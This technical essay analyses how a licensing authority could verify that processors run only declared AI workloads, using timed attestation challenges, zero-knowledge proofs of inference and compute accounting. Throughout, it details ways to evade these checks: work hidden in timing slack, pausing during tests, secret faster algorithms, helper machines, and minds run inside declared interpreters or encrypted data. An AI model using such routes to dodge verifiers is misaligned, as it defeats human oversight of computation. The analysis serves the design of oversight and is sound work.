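Suppose the fastest possible solution on this hardware takes a time *t*, and the verifier accepts answers up to a deadline *D*. A prover who answers just in time could have spent at most this share of the processor on other work:

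1 − *t*/*D*.

If *t* is 1 second and *D* is 1.05 seconds, the test leaves 4.8 per cent of arithmetic capacity spare. This figure applies only while the test is running.

### From small devices to PCs

The idea of timed challenges comes from software-based attestation, which, without relying on special security hardware, checks what software a device is running. Seshadri and colleagues developed one such method, SWATT, for small embedded devices. The device reads its memory in a pseudorandom order and combines what it reads into a checksum, a short number that depends on all the data. Malicious code can keep a clean copy of the data it has overwritten, but it must then check whether to redirect each read to that copy, and the extra instructions delay the answer.

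SWATT computes its checksum over the whole memory, which takes too long on larger machines. Pioneer, which Seshadri and colleagues designed for Pentium 4 PCs, computes the checksum only over the checking program itself. Once the verifier has confirmed that this program is intact, the program can safely start other software.

Doku and Dinda (2025) object in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* that timed-challenge schemes have no proven limit on how much extra work a device could hide. The survey *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes software-based methods as cheap but dependent on strong assumptions that may be hard to meet.

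### Occupying a whole GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) adapts the method to an AI processor, the Nvidia A100, which has 108 multiprocessors. SAGE's checksum runs 2,048 threads on each multiprocessor and gives each thread 32 registers, the processor's fastest storage. Together the threads fill all 65,536 registers on that multiprocessor. If a hidden program needs some of them, the displaced values go to slower memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

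The challenge must also keep the arithmetic units busy. In each round, the checksum reads from a pseudorandom place in memory, and the data takes 250 cycles or more to arrive. While waiting, the threads do shifts and additions that also affect the result. The multiprocessor switches between 64 groups of threads and can run four at a time, so each group waits 15 cycles out of 16. With at least 17 useful instructions for every read, a delay of 250 cycles does not slow the computation.

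The best version ran at 99 per cent of the GPU's peak speed. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the 428 in each round, the minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just past the deadline.

By the formula above, this deadline leaves a slack of 0.46 per cent. An A100 can do about 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the slack is enough for four copies of the 1 GB language model from the earlier examples, each producing ten tokens a second. The true figure may be higher because AI programs do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, units for multiplying matrices, which the checksum doesn't use. A tensor core instruction still displaces a checksum instruction, but it does many times as much arithmetic.

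The version with this precise timing also lacked SAGE's defence against an attacker who runs an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy of the original. The full design prevents this by rewriting some of its own instructions as it runs. On the A100, these changes take effect only if the program is too big for the instruction cache, and constantly reloading instructions cut the speed to 75 per cent of peak. This leaves a quarter of the capacity unused, and a hidden program might use it without slowing the checksum.

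Adding an inner loop brought the speed back to 100 per cent of peak, but a fast server CPU then needed more than eight minutes to compute the correct answer to a 12-second test, and 21.6 seconds even for the half-second test. The verifier chooses the inputs, so it can at least do this work in advance.

SAGE's checksum covers at most 2 MB of the A100's 40 GB of memory, so a hidden model can stay in the rest while the checksum runs.

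### What timing noise can hide

Suppose a task takes an average of 1.00 seconds on an idle processor and 1.02 seconds on one that is also running a hidden program, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds in both cases. To keep false alarms down to 1 per cent, the verifier has to set the deadline at 1.07 seconds, which the processor with the hidden program would miss only 5 per cent of the time. A deadline of 1.01 seconds would catch the hidden program 63 per cent of the time, but an honest processor would also fail 37 per cent of the time.

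Averaging repeated tests reduces these errors. The average over *n* independent runs has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √*n*, so 49 runs reduce it from 30 milliseconds to 4.3. If the verifier requires the average to stay below 1.01 seconds, it makes each kind of error only 1 per cent of the time. But the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the slowdown, so detecting a program that slows the task by 0.2 per cent takes about 4,900 runs, or 80 minutes of testing.

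SAGE's timing is much steadier. One copy of the small language model would slow its checksum by about half a millisecond. A single test would detect the slowdown less than 3 per cent of the time, but 68 tests, which take 34 seconds, would detect it with the same 1 per cent error rates.

Averaging removes only the noise that varies independently from run to run. If a warm room makes the processor's clock run 1 per cent slow all afternoon, the average time over a million runs will still be 1 per cent too high. Doku and Dinda found that overheating alone can slow a test by tens of milliseconds. They recommend fixing the clock speed, cooling the processor and remeasuring the normal time whenever conditions change.

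The normal time can be wrong, because a dishonest owner could leave a hidden program running while the verifier measures it. The slowdown from that program would then look normal in later challenges. The verifier should therefore measure the normal time on identical hardware that it controls.

### Four tests for AI processors

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried four timed tests on GPUs that were also running language models. They wanted signals that a verifier could use without trusting the GPU or its server.

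One test is an ordinary proof of work, in which the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Monfared and colleagues used the memory-hard function Argon2id as the hash.

Another timed challenge uses verifiable delay functions, which take a fixed number of sequential steps to compute but can be checked quickly. Here, each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after division by a large fixed number. Extra cores can't speed up a chain, because no core can start in the middle without knowing the value there. A single chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so up to 256 ran at once.

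The puzzles for the tensor cores involved multiplying two matrices with 32,768 rows and columns each, which takes about 7 × 10^13 operations by the standard method. To check a claimed product, the verifier multiplies it by a random column of numbers, multiplies the same column by the two original matrices in turn, and compares the results. Five rounds of this check take about 2,000 times less work than the full multiplication. In the usual version of the check, each round misses a wrong product at most half the time, so all five rounds miss it at most about 3 per cent of the time.

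The memory-residency test fills 60 GB of GPU memory with random data and later requires a hash that depends on that data. If the data has moved to the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection.

| Test | What it mainly occupies | GPU | Effect of a competing language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Longer delay with a 9 GB model than with a 2 GB one |
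| Verifiable delay functions | General-purpose cores | T4 | Delay depended on how much the model used the same cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | H100 | Longer delay with larger models |
| Memory residency | HBM | H100 | Clear delay when a 72-billion-parameter model did not fit beside the data |

No single test occupies the whole GPU, so a verifier would have to run several of them together.

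Proof of work is also poorly suited to timing, because the length of a search depends on luck. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. To detect a 2 per cent slowdown with 1 per cent error rates, the verifier needs about 54,000 solved puzzles, compared with 49 runs of the steadier task above. It can collect the solutions sooner by making the puzzles easier. Monfared and colleagues compared workloads using 300 solutions each, enough to detect a slowdown of roughly a quarter. The delay functions gave much more consistent times.

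In the memory test, moving all 60 GB of data to main memory added more than 350 milliseconds. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, making room for a 1 GB model would add about 6 milliseconds. The paper doesn't report whether the test could detect a delay that small. The prover might not need to move anything, because 60 GB of data leaves about 20 GB free on an 80 GB processor.

Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. They set no formal thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. The competing workloads were ordinary language models, and a program designed to stay within the timing noise would be harder to detect.

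### A proven minimum

All these tests rest on the assumption that nobody has a faster program. In 2019 Gligor and Woo removed this assumption for one particular calculation, using a detailed theoretical model of a computer. The calculation treats the words in memory, *v*₀ to *v*_*d*, as the coefficients of a polynomial after combining each with a pseudorandom number *s*ᵢ:

*H* = Σ (*v*ᵢ ⊕ *s*ᵢ) *x*^*i* mod *p*.

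The verifier picks *x* and *k* more random numbers, and the device computes every *s*ᵢ from them. The best way to evaluate the polynomial is Horner's rule, which starts with the coefficient of the highest power, then repeatedly multiplies by *x* and adds the next coefficient. For example, 2*x*² + 3*x* + 4 becomes (2*x* + 3)*x* + 4, which takes two multiplications instead of three.

Gligor and Woo proved that any program that gives the right answer needs at least *k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* clock cycles, except with probability at most 3/*p*. With *k* = 4 and a million words (*d* = 1 million), that is 120 million cycles. If the honest program needs exactly this much memory and time, and the machine has no spare memory, an extra program can't run without causing a delay.

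Doku and Dinda built a working version called TrustCheckpoints on a small computer with an ARM processor. Its algorithm, MULTIPASS, goes through 192 KB of fast on-chip memory 500 times in pseudorandom order. A hidden program can't stay in that memory because it would displace data the calculation needs, so it has to move out to slower memory and back on every pass. The total delay grows in proportion to the number of passes, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number.

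The test took 9.59 seconds with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds, or 0.002 per cent, about a hundred times steadier than SAGE. Moving a single word out to main memory on each pass added about 4 milliseconds. Using a faster storage area on the chip instead added about 1 millisecond, which is more than five standard deviations. Doku and Dinda missed none of these attacks, but they ran each one only 50 times, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

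The proof covers the polynomial but not the random order or the repeated passes. Each word took an average of 0.78 microseconds, which is hundreds of clock cycles, so someone might find a faster way to do the parts the proof doesn't cover.

The prototype also tested just one core, with the others switched off. A second core could help a cheat, because a polynomial can be split in half and two cores can evaluate the halves separately, then combine the results. Doku and Dinda argue that parallel hardware wouldn't help because every step needs the result of the one before, but the two halves don't depend on each other. Each core of a many-core processor would therefore need its own challenge. Ivanov and colleagues suggest extending Gligor and Woo's approach to GPUs but leave this to future work.

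### Better algorithms and faster clocks

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) argued in a preprint that nobody could speed up its checksum because it already ran at the GPU's peak speed. That doesn't follow, since a program can keep every unit busy with unnecessary steps. The final version drops the claim and accepts that long runs of shifts and additions may have shortcuts. Its checksum breaks up these runs with memory reads, so that a shortcut should add more time than it saves.

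Strassen's method for matrix multiplication replaces eight multiplications of half-sized matrices with seven, but requires some extra additions. If the verifier sets its deadline by the standard method, a prover using Strassen's could have up to an eighth of the GPU free. The verifier can base the deadline on the fastest published method, but it can't know about a faster one that the prover keeps secret.

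A faster clock has the same effect. If the prover raises the clock speed by 5 per cent, a one-second task takes 0.952 seconds, and the prover can spend the rest of the second on other work. Doku and Dinda suggest controlling the clock from outside the processor, but they assume the attacker can't alter the hardware. SAGE makes a similar assumption, because it is designed to protect a machine's owner against remote attackers. A licensing authority can't assume this, so it also has to check the hardware for a faster clock or hidden units.

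### Answers from another machine

As in the memory tests, a second computer could answer for the tested one. SAGE's verifier runs on the same server as the GPU, and Ivanov and colleagues propose making the timing margin shorter than the time it takes to send the challenge over a network. But SAGE's own margin is 2.3 milliseconds, and a message can reach another server in the same building in a few microseconds.

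A time limit is less likely to expose a helper that is faster than the declared processor. A GPU that is 10 per cent faster would save 45 milliseconds on the half-second test, enough time for a signal to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Shorter tests reduce this advantage but don't rule out help from nearby machines.

To test several GPUs in one server, Ivanov and colleagues start with the most powerful and keep each GPU under the control of the verified program while they test the next. In a data centre, the verifier could test all the connected machines at once, as with memory filling, and cut or monitor the links to any other machines.

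Monfared and colleagues considered using rounding errors, which differ slightly between GPU models, to identify the GPU that computed an answer. This method can detect an answer from a different model of GPU, but not one from another GPU of the same model. They accept that limitation, but a licensing authority couldn't, since a data centre may have thousands of identical GPUs.

### Stopping during the test

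A hidden program can also stop when a challenge arrives and resume afterwards. Unannounced challenges don't prevent this, because each challenge goes through the prover's own software, which can stop the program before starting the task. The small language model could finish a token and stop in about 20 microseconds, well within SAGE's margin. A stopped program still needs somewhere to keep its state, so the verifier could fill the memory during the challenge, but that would also remove the declared program from memory.

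SAGE instead has the checksum program start the declared program itself after the test, without handing back control. If the declared program leaves part of the GPU free, something else could run there. The preprint proposed filling the unused part with idle threads, while the final version relies on developers to write programs that occupy the whole GPU. Both ideas depend on the hardware running the verified program correctly, so they offer less protection against an owner who could have altered the hardware.

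The verifier could instead test continuously, but then the declared program loses processor time. Monfared and colleagues found that running proof of work or delay functions continuously beside a legitimate language model noticeably slowed the model and increased power use. Their memory test ran only at random moments and hardly slowed the model, though the test's data took up most of the memory. *RealSWATT*, by Surminski, Niesler and colleagues, addresses a similar conflict in factory and medical equipment, which has to meet real-time deadlines and can't pause for a test.

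If Cankaya's 1 per cent target for the cost of verification also applied to processor time, the verifier could run one half-second SAGE test every 50 seconds. A hidden program that stopped for each test would keep 99 per cent of its running time.

A continuous test could also run at low priority and use only the capacity that the declared program leaves free. Suppose the prover says the declared program takes 60 per cent of the processor, and the test uses the other 40. The processor is full, but the verifier is relying on the prover's claim about the 60 per cent. The declared program might need only 30 per cent, with a hidden program using the other 30.

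## Does proof that the declared program ran rule out a hidden one?

Verifiable computation lets a prover show that the declared program turned a stated input into a stated output, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the program again. Such proofs now exist for language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They don't rule out a hidden program, because they are evidence about an output and not about the machine that produced it. A mind could also run inside the declared program itself.

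### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A verifier can check a claimed product *C* of two matrices *A* and *B* with Freivalds' algorithm, the random check that Monfared and colleagues used for their matrix puzzles. In one version, the verifier multiplies each row of *A* by a random number, adds the rows, multiplies the sum by *B*, and compares the result with the sum of *C*'s rows weighted by the same random numbers.

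Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the verifier's random numbers are 1 and 2, the check goes as follows:

- Rows of *A* combined: 1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (7, 10)
- That row times *B*: 7 × (5, 6) + 10 × (7, 8) = (105, 122)
- Rows of *C* combined: 1 × (19, 22) + 2 × (43, 50) = (105, 122)

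If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last line would give (105, 124) and the check would fail. The verifier would miss this error only if its second random number were 0. If a verifier picks its random numbers from about two billion values and does all arithmetic modulo a prime of that size, it misses a wrong product about once in two billion tries. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, while the check takes about 50 million.

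This saving disappears when a language model writes a reply, because the model produces one token at a time and most of its work is multiplying a large weight matrix by a single column of numbers. Combining the rows of the matrix then takes as many multiplications as computing the product itself. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) combines only a few rows instead. That alone would be a poor test, since a verifier that looks at 100 of 10,000 rows has a 1 per cent chance of finding a single wrong entry. *Maverick* therefore applies an error-correcting code, which mixes the entries so that one error changes many of the encoded ones. If it changed a quarter of them, 72 random samples would miss it only about once in a billion tries. Encoding the weight matrix is slow, but it has to be done only once per model.

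With this method, a laptop without a separate graphics processor could check Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) while a remote server generated 7 to 15 tokens a second. The server did almost no extra work. But the laptop needs data computed from the weights and calculates the model's non-linear steps itself, so the method suits models whose weights are public. Keeping the weights secret requires a different kind of proof.

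### Sumcheck

Many of these proofs use a protocol called sumcheck, which shows that a very long sum has the claimed value. Take the polynomial

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 18 when *x* and *y* each run through 0 and 1. The four values are 1, 3, 4 and 10, so the claim is true. The verifier could add them itself, but it couldn't do that for a billion terms.

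The prover first adds up the terms over *y* only and sends the verifier the resulting line, 5 + 8*x*. At *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 the line gives 5 and 13, which add up to 18 as claimed. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5, where the line gives 45. The prover has to justify this number, so it sends *f*(5, *y*) = 11 + 23*y*. At *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 this gives 11 and 34, which add up to 45. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 2, where the second line gives 57. It then calculates *f*(5, 2) itself and also gets 57, so it accepts.

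A prover who claimed 20 instead of 18 would have to send a false first line, such as 6 + 8*x*. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random *x* almost always leaves the prover with another false claim, here 46 instead of 45. The prover then has to defend that number in the next round, and the verifier exposes it with its own calculation at the end. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

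Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. A proof for a neural network starts from the output and works back through the layers, each time replacing a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer before. Non-linear functions are awkward to write as polynomials, so the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

### Short proofs and secret weights

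At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier still needs a value that depends on the weights. The prover has already committed to the weights, and modern commitments allow it to prove that value without sending them. The prover can use the same commitment for every request, so the verifier also learns that the model hasn't changed.

The verifier doesn't have to take part live. The prover can obtain the random challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far, and since it can't predict the hash, it can't pick convenient challenges. The exchange becomes a file anyone can check later. Cryptographers call such a proof succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation.

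A zero-knowledge proof also hides the data. The prover adds random masks to its messages so that the checks still work but the messages reveal only that the claim is true. An ordinary succinct proof may leak a little of the data each time. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, estimates that about 20,000 proofs from his system would reveal the model's weights, and recommends the system only for open models. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, hides the weights and combines proofs recursively, by proving that a checker accepted an earlier proof. Solberg plans to use recursion to shrink his proofs.

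### What proofs for language models cost

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. CPU-based systems have since proved runs of much smaller models. Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in under 25 seconds (*zkGPT*, 2025). DeepProve (2026) proves the generation of a whole reply, and its developers report a speed of 86 tokens a minute for Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3.

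Proofs now exist for the largest models too. Solberg's Sable runs on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026, runs on one H100 and hides the weights. The figures for FlashProve come from Solberg and from Merbaum and colleagues, who compare their own systems with it.

| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
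| FlashProve, H100 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 1,024 | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | about 21 s |
| Sable, RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Sable, RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Sable, RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

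By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after the 1,024 already processed, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they cover when Solberg's own software does both. The 4,096-token proof takes about 90 times as long as inference with standard 8-bit software on the same processor, and costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proofs of training have larger slowdowns. VeriLoRA proves single steps of fine-tuning, in which a small add-on to a finished model learns from new data. Its developers put the slowdown at about 1,000 times, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

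These figures have been falling quickly. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Xia and colleagues list the company Attestable's claim of 53 proved tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on an H100, but note that it comes from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed.

If proving a request took 50 times as long as answering it, a licensing authority that wanted a proof of every request would need about 50 proving processors for each declared one. It would also have no proof that those processors lacked spare capacity. To keep the proving work within one per cent of the declared work, the authority could ask for proofs of only one request in 5,000, or 200 a month on a machine that answers a million requests a month. If the prover had to commit to all its answers before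 the authority chose which to check, and at least 2.3 per cent of them were false, the 200 proofs would expose it with 99 per cent probability.

### Why proving takes so long

A proof needs exact arithmetic, but AI software rounds constantly, and its results depend on the order of the additions. Developers therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely next token differs from the original's at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard text, and the score on the question set MMLU drops from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent. If the owner serves the original model but proves the whole-number version, the proof doesn't cover the calculation that produced the customer's output.

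The whole numbers in these proofs also have to wrap round at a prime. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 10 are the same number, so a prover could swap them unless the proof also showed that every value was below 7. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a language model come within a factor of two of that. Solberg had to limit every intermediate result so that none could wrap round unnoticed. Older systems avoid the problem by using 256-bit numbers, but each 256-bit multiplication takes many ordinary ones. The tensor cores that make AI processors fast were of no use for these proofs until very recently.

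The prover must also account for every intermediate value, most of which ordinary software discards immediately. Solberg's proof for 16,384 tokens covers about 600 billion values, or 37 million per token, and about 700 billion table lookups. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates a total of 2.9 TB of GPU memory. The proof fits on an 80 GB processor only because the prover works through the layers one at a time. A longer step with a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB processor but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one.

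All this data needs commitments, which are slow to make. Xia and colleagues cite 463 seconds on a server CPU to commit to and prove a polynomial with 268 million coefficients. When they broke down the running time of six provers, no single task dominated in all six. In their fine-tuning tests, the time spent on the fixed weights stayed at about 12 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time spent on intermediate values grew about ninefold. Longer inputs therefore reduce the time per token spent on the weights.

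Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove ordinary floating-point inference without substituting whole-number arithmetic, while keeping the weights and hidden prompts secret. The method checks the rounding of each operation separately. In tests with five models on Nvidia's Blackwell processors, it rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix work. Tests on honest results don't measure how well the method resists cheating, so that part of the claim rests on the accompanying formal proofs. Song is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint.

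### What a correct output leaves open

A proof of inference shows that the declared function, with the committed weights, gives this output for this input. That is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 13 = 91, so it holds regardless of which machine did the calculation, when, or what else that machine was running. The prover might have computed the answer last week, or on a different machine while the declared one ran a hidden workload.

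To limit slack, the verifier needs a lower bound on the capacity that the declared work used. The proof doesn't provide one for arithmetic, because the same output can take very different amounts of work. One reason is prefix caching, which Song lists among the normal features of a commercial service. When many requests begin with the same text, the server processes that text once and reuses the results. Suppose 1,000 requests share an opening of 4,000 tokens and each adds 100 of its own. Caching reduces the number of tokens the server processes from 4.1 million to 104,000. A verifier that assumed the server had processed every request in full would overestimate the declared work almost 40 times, and the difference could hide a great deal of other work.

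A proof also doesn't show that the GPU held the whole model in memory at once. Sable loads the model one layer at a time. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B take about 30 GB, but the prover never used more than 18.1 GiB of GPU memory for the 4,096-token proof, and the proof is still correct.

Xia and colleagues note that a valid proof of inference doesn't necessarily mean the machine ran a large model. They ask developers to show that each faster proof still provides the guarantee users care about, and add that better hardware alone can't fix this. For an open model, the verifier can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the prover's, and Solberg's design lets anyone do this.

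When a model's weights are secret, a licensing authority needs other evidence. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a committed model achieved a stated benchmark result. The authority could ask for such a result along with the ordinary proofs. A high score would show that the committed model has certain abilities, but would be weaker evidence of how much arithmetic each answer took, since a small model may match a larger one on a particular test.

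The verifier could also send an unpredictable input and set a deadline, requiring the output, or a commitment to it, within the normal running time. The proof could follow later, since it takes 50 times as long as the answer. In Solberg's system, the random choices in a reply depend on a number chosen by the client, so the prover can't prepare a randomly sampled reply beforehand. The deadline would turn the declared work into a timed challenge and bring back the weaknesses of that method, because a prover with a faster secret program or a second machine could meet the deadline with capacity to spare.

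### An independent witness

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), address part of this problem for training runs. They note that a trainer who supplies all the commitments could invent a consistent record of computations that never happened. Their proposal therefore adds devices that the trainer doesn't control. As in Cankaya's design, these devices sit on the cables between servers and record hashes of the traffic, and the trainer must later prove that the declared training step would have produced exactly that traffic.

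The trainer first commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model. During training, the processors hash six blocks of intermediate results in every layer and publish the hashes. When an auditor picks a step, the trainer runs it again from stored weights and supplies the intermediate results. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that any program written for it ran correctly, then checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation against the hashes. The check works with the processors' own floating-point arithmetic, so the trainer doesn't need a whole-number version of the model.

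Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, excluding the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making the processors round in the same way every time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests on eight H100s. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover models that use only part of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning, or training spread over several data centres.

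The network devices record only traffic between servers, not traffic on the fast links between processors inside one server. A typical AI server has eight processors, so a mouse emulation that needs four for its memory could run inside one server without sending anything past the devices. The recorded traffic is good evidence that the declared training took place, but it can't show whether the servers were idle or full between messages.

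### Minds inside the declared program

The bound *H* ≤ *C* − *U* limits what runs alongside the declared program. A mind running inside that program counts toward *U*, so the verifier could not rule it out even by proving that every byte and every operation went to the declared program.

This is clearest for programs that run other programs. An interpreter reads a program as data and carries out its instructions. If the owner declares the interpreter and then gives it a brain emulation as input, the declaration is still accurate and a proof of correct execution is still valid. A zero-knowledge proof can also keep the input secret. The virtual machine in the training proposal is such an interpreter, so declaring it means little unless the declaration also covers the programs it is given.

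AI software raises the same problem in a milder form. The code for running a language model is mostly a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, and the weights are data, so the same code could run a licensed model and later an unlicensed one with the same layout. The licence therefore has to specify a commitment to particular weights as well as the program.

Encryption can hide data even from someone who watches the machine. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the result. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) lists several groups that have run language models this way and describes the overhead as significant. The machine's owner may not know what the customer's data contains, and then cannot disclose it to the verifier.

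The extra computation needed for encryption would exclude the largest minds first. If encryption multiplied the arithmetic by a thousand, a mouse emulation would need 10^17 operations a second, which would take about a hundred current AI processors running at full speed. The 1 GB language model from the earlier examples would need 2 × 10^13 operations a second to produce ten tokens a second, which one processor could handle. Encrypted data also takes more memory, so the real requirement would be higher in both cases.

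### One model and many characters

A licensed language model could also produce an unlicensed mind during its normal work, if the licence counts each character the model plays as a separate mind. In Shiller's example, one model produces a hundred virtual friends. Whether each friend would meet his criteria for a digital mind depends largely on what the system retains between conversations.

Suppose a rack of 100 processors runs 25 copies of one model, each on four processors. Each copy handles 32 conversations at a time, and in each conversation the model plays two characters. Both the number of minds and the evidence the verifier needs depend on the unit the licence counts.

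| Unit counted as one mind | Number on the rack | What the verifier has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | 1 | Which weights the machines use |
| A running copy of the model | 25 | Which processors work together |
| A conversation | 800 | Which requests continue an earlier one |
| A character | 1,600 | What the text says |

Only the first two numbers have much to do with the hardware. On Solberg's processor, Qwen2.5-32B generated 27.5 tokens a second in a single conversation and 428.5 in total when it handled 32 at once. Each of the 32 received about 13 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. In both cases, memory held only one copy of the weights. A verifier could not work out how many characters the model was playing by measuring how full the memory for weights was or how busy the processor was.

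The boundaries of one character are unclear too. Its conversation may run on one group of processors in the morning and another in the evening, with only the text so far carried over. The character does not run between messages. If the licence covers a character as one continuing mind, the verifier has to link the separate requests that belong to it, even when each looks ordinary.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. On that view, running the same mind twice creates more experience even if nothing new happens the second time. This would affect verification, because making a proof involves recalculating the model's intermediate values, and Solberg's prover goes through the model more than once to save memory. If the declared program contained a mind, proving that the program had run correctly might amount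 to running the mind again, and the licence would have to state whether that needs permission.

### What an inspector would have to examine

The authority can't rely on a general test for whether a program contains a mind. Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The authority can avoid this problem by approving a short list of programs and refusing the rest. An approved program would have fixed weights and a fixed purpose, and it couldn't run code supplied by the user. This would exclude much ordinary computing, including most cloud services, where customers rent machines to run their own programs.

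The program's memory between requests also matters. If an approved language model erases everything after each reply and accepts at most 4,096 tokens, a character can survive only if someone sends its history, at most about 3,000 words, back in with the next request. The inspector would then know to look for continuing characters in the inputs. A program that keeps its own notes, searches a database or updates its weights could also store a character there, so the inspection would have to cover those too.

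Reading the inputs conflicts with the secrecy that made zero-knowledge proofs attractive. Song's method can prove that the provider used the hidden prompt it had committed to, but the proof doesn't reveal whether that prompt is for summarizing a contract or for running a companion with lasting goals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want trainers to prove that their data passed a stated filter without showing the data. An authority could ask for the same kind of proof for prompts and stored histories. The filter would probably be a language model itself, so its run would need a proof too. If it were as large as the declared model and processed the same text, it would roughly double the computation needed for proving.

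The filter would also make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, ten of which involve an unlicensed character. If the filter finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, the inspector would receive about 1,009 conversations a day, nine of them real cases. Somebody would have to read them, or the owner would have to accept restrictions on a thousand innocent users. For encrypted conversations, the customer would have to run the filter and supply the proof, since the owner of the machine doesn't have the key.

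## Can declared work account for a machine's whole capacity?

Compute accounting is an attempt to measure how much of a machine's capacity the declared work used, which a proof of correct output doesn't show. The verifier works out the least processor time and memory each declared job could have needed, adds up the results, and compares the totals with what the machine had available. If a rack had 2,400 processor-hours available in a day and the declared jobs needed at least 2,300, a hidden program could have used at most 100.

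The method has five steps:

1. The prover commits to a record of every job, with its model, software, inputs, outputs, processors and times.
2. Network taps, the hashing devices on the cables, cover the traffic. Traffic that no record explains then points to a missing job.
3. The verifier picks records at random and runs those jobs again in a sealed facility.
4. It puts a price on the verified work, in processor time and memory.
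5. It compares the sum of the prices with the machine's capacity.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same sequence, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others check it, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They warn that this argument is hard to make for most ways of classifying work.

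The idea began with training in 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips securely log some values during a training run so that inspectors could rerun parts of the declared run and compare. The 2025 FlexHEG reports propose putting a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. Baker and colleagues worked out how to check whether declared work accounts for a machine's whole capacity using devices outside the chip, which suits existing hardware.

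Re-executing the declared job shows only that it gives the recorded result. To count the job against the machine's capacity, the verifier also needs evidence that the prover couldn't have obtained that result with less computation. Baker and colleagues call the first property faithfulness and the second uniqueness. They list many possible tests for uniqueness, such as requiring the prover to reproduce intermediate results, but say it is unclear which would be enough.

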